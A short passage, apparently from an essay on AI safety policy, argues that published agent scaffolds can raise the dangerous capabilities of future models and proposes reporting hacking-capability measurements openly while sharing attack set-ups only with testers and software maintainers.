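But drawing out one model's unused capability doesn't reduce the amount in the next. Newer models gained more from large token budgets in AISI's tests, and the Darwin Gödel Machine's bug-fixing scaffold also helped the next Claude model. A published scaffold could therefore make a future model more dangerous on the day it comes out, although the developer could at least test the model with that scaffold. Better scaffolds also speed up AI research, which could bring new models sooner and shorten the time that the early warning was supposed to provide.

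The case for openness is strongest for measurements and weakest for working methods of attack. A developer can report publicly that a new set-up doubled a model's success at hacking, but share the set-up itself only with other testers and the people who maintain the vulnerable software. The maintainers can then start repairs before attackers have the same set-up.
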